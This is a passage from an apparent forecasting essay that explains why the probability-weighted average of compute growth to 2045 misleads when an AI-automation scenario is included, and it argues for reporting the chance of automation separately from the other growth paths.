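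Because growth compounds, the average across the three paths depends on how it is calculated. Weighting the three gains by their odds gives an average of about 28-fold. Averaging the growth rates on a logarithmic scale, with the same weights, gives about 17-fold, or 1.33× a year. The 17-fold figure better describes a typical outcome, and it is close to the 18-fold gain in the tightest-limit example if efficiency grows 1.175× a year. The 28-fold average is higher because the high path, with odds of one in ten, contributes almost a third of it.

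Automation has a much larger effect on the average. If AI and robots made chip output grow 1.8× a year from 2035, and efficiency still grew 1.2× a year, yearly compute would rise about 2,200-fold by 2045. If that outcome has a 20% chance, the average gain across all paths is about 460-fold. No scenario here comes near that average, so it would mislead both a company planning fabs for a world without automation and one preparing for automation.

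Forecasters should therefore report the chance of automation separately from the other growth paths. For example, a forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that automation speeds up chipmaking before 2045 could report a 70% chance of the paths above, with a typical gain of 17-fold, and a 30% chance of much faster growth, with a gain that depends mainly on when the speedup starts. Readers who expect automation in 2028 or 2040 could then change the 30% without rebuilding the rest of the forecast.
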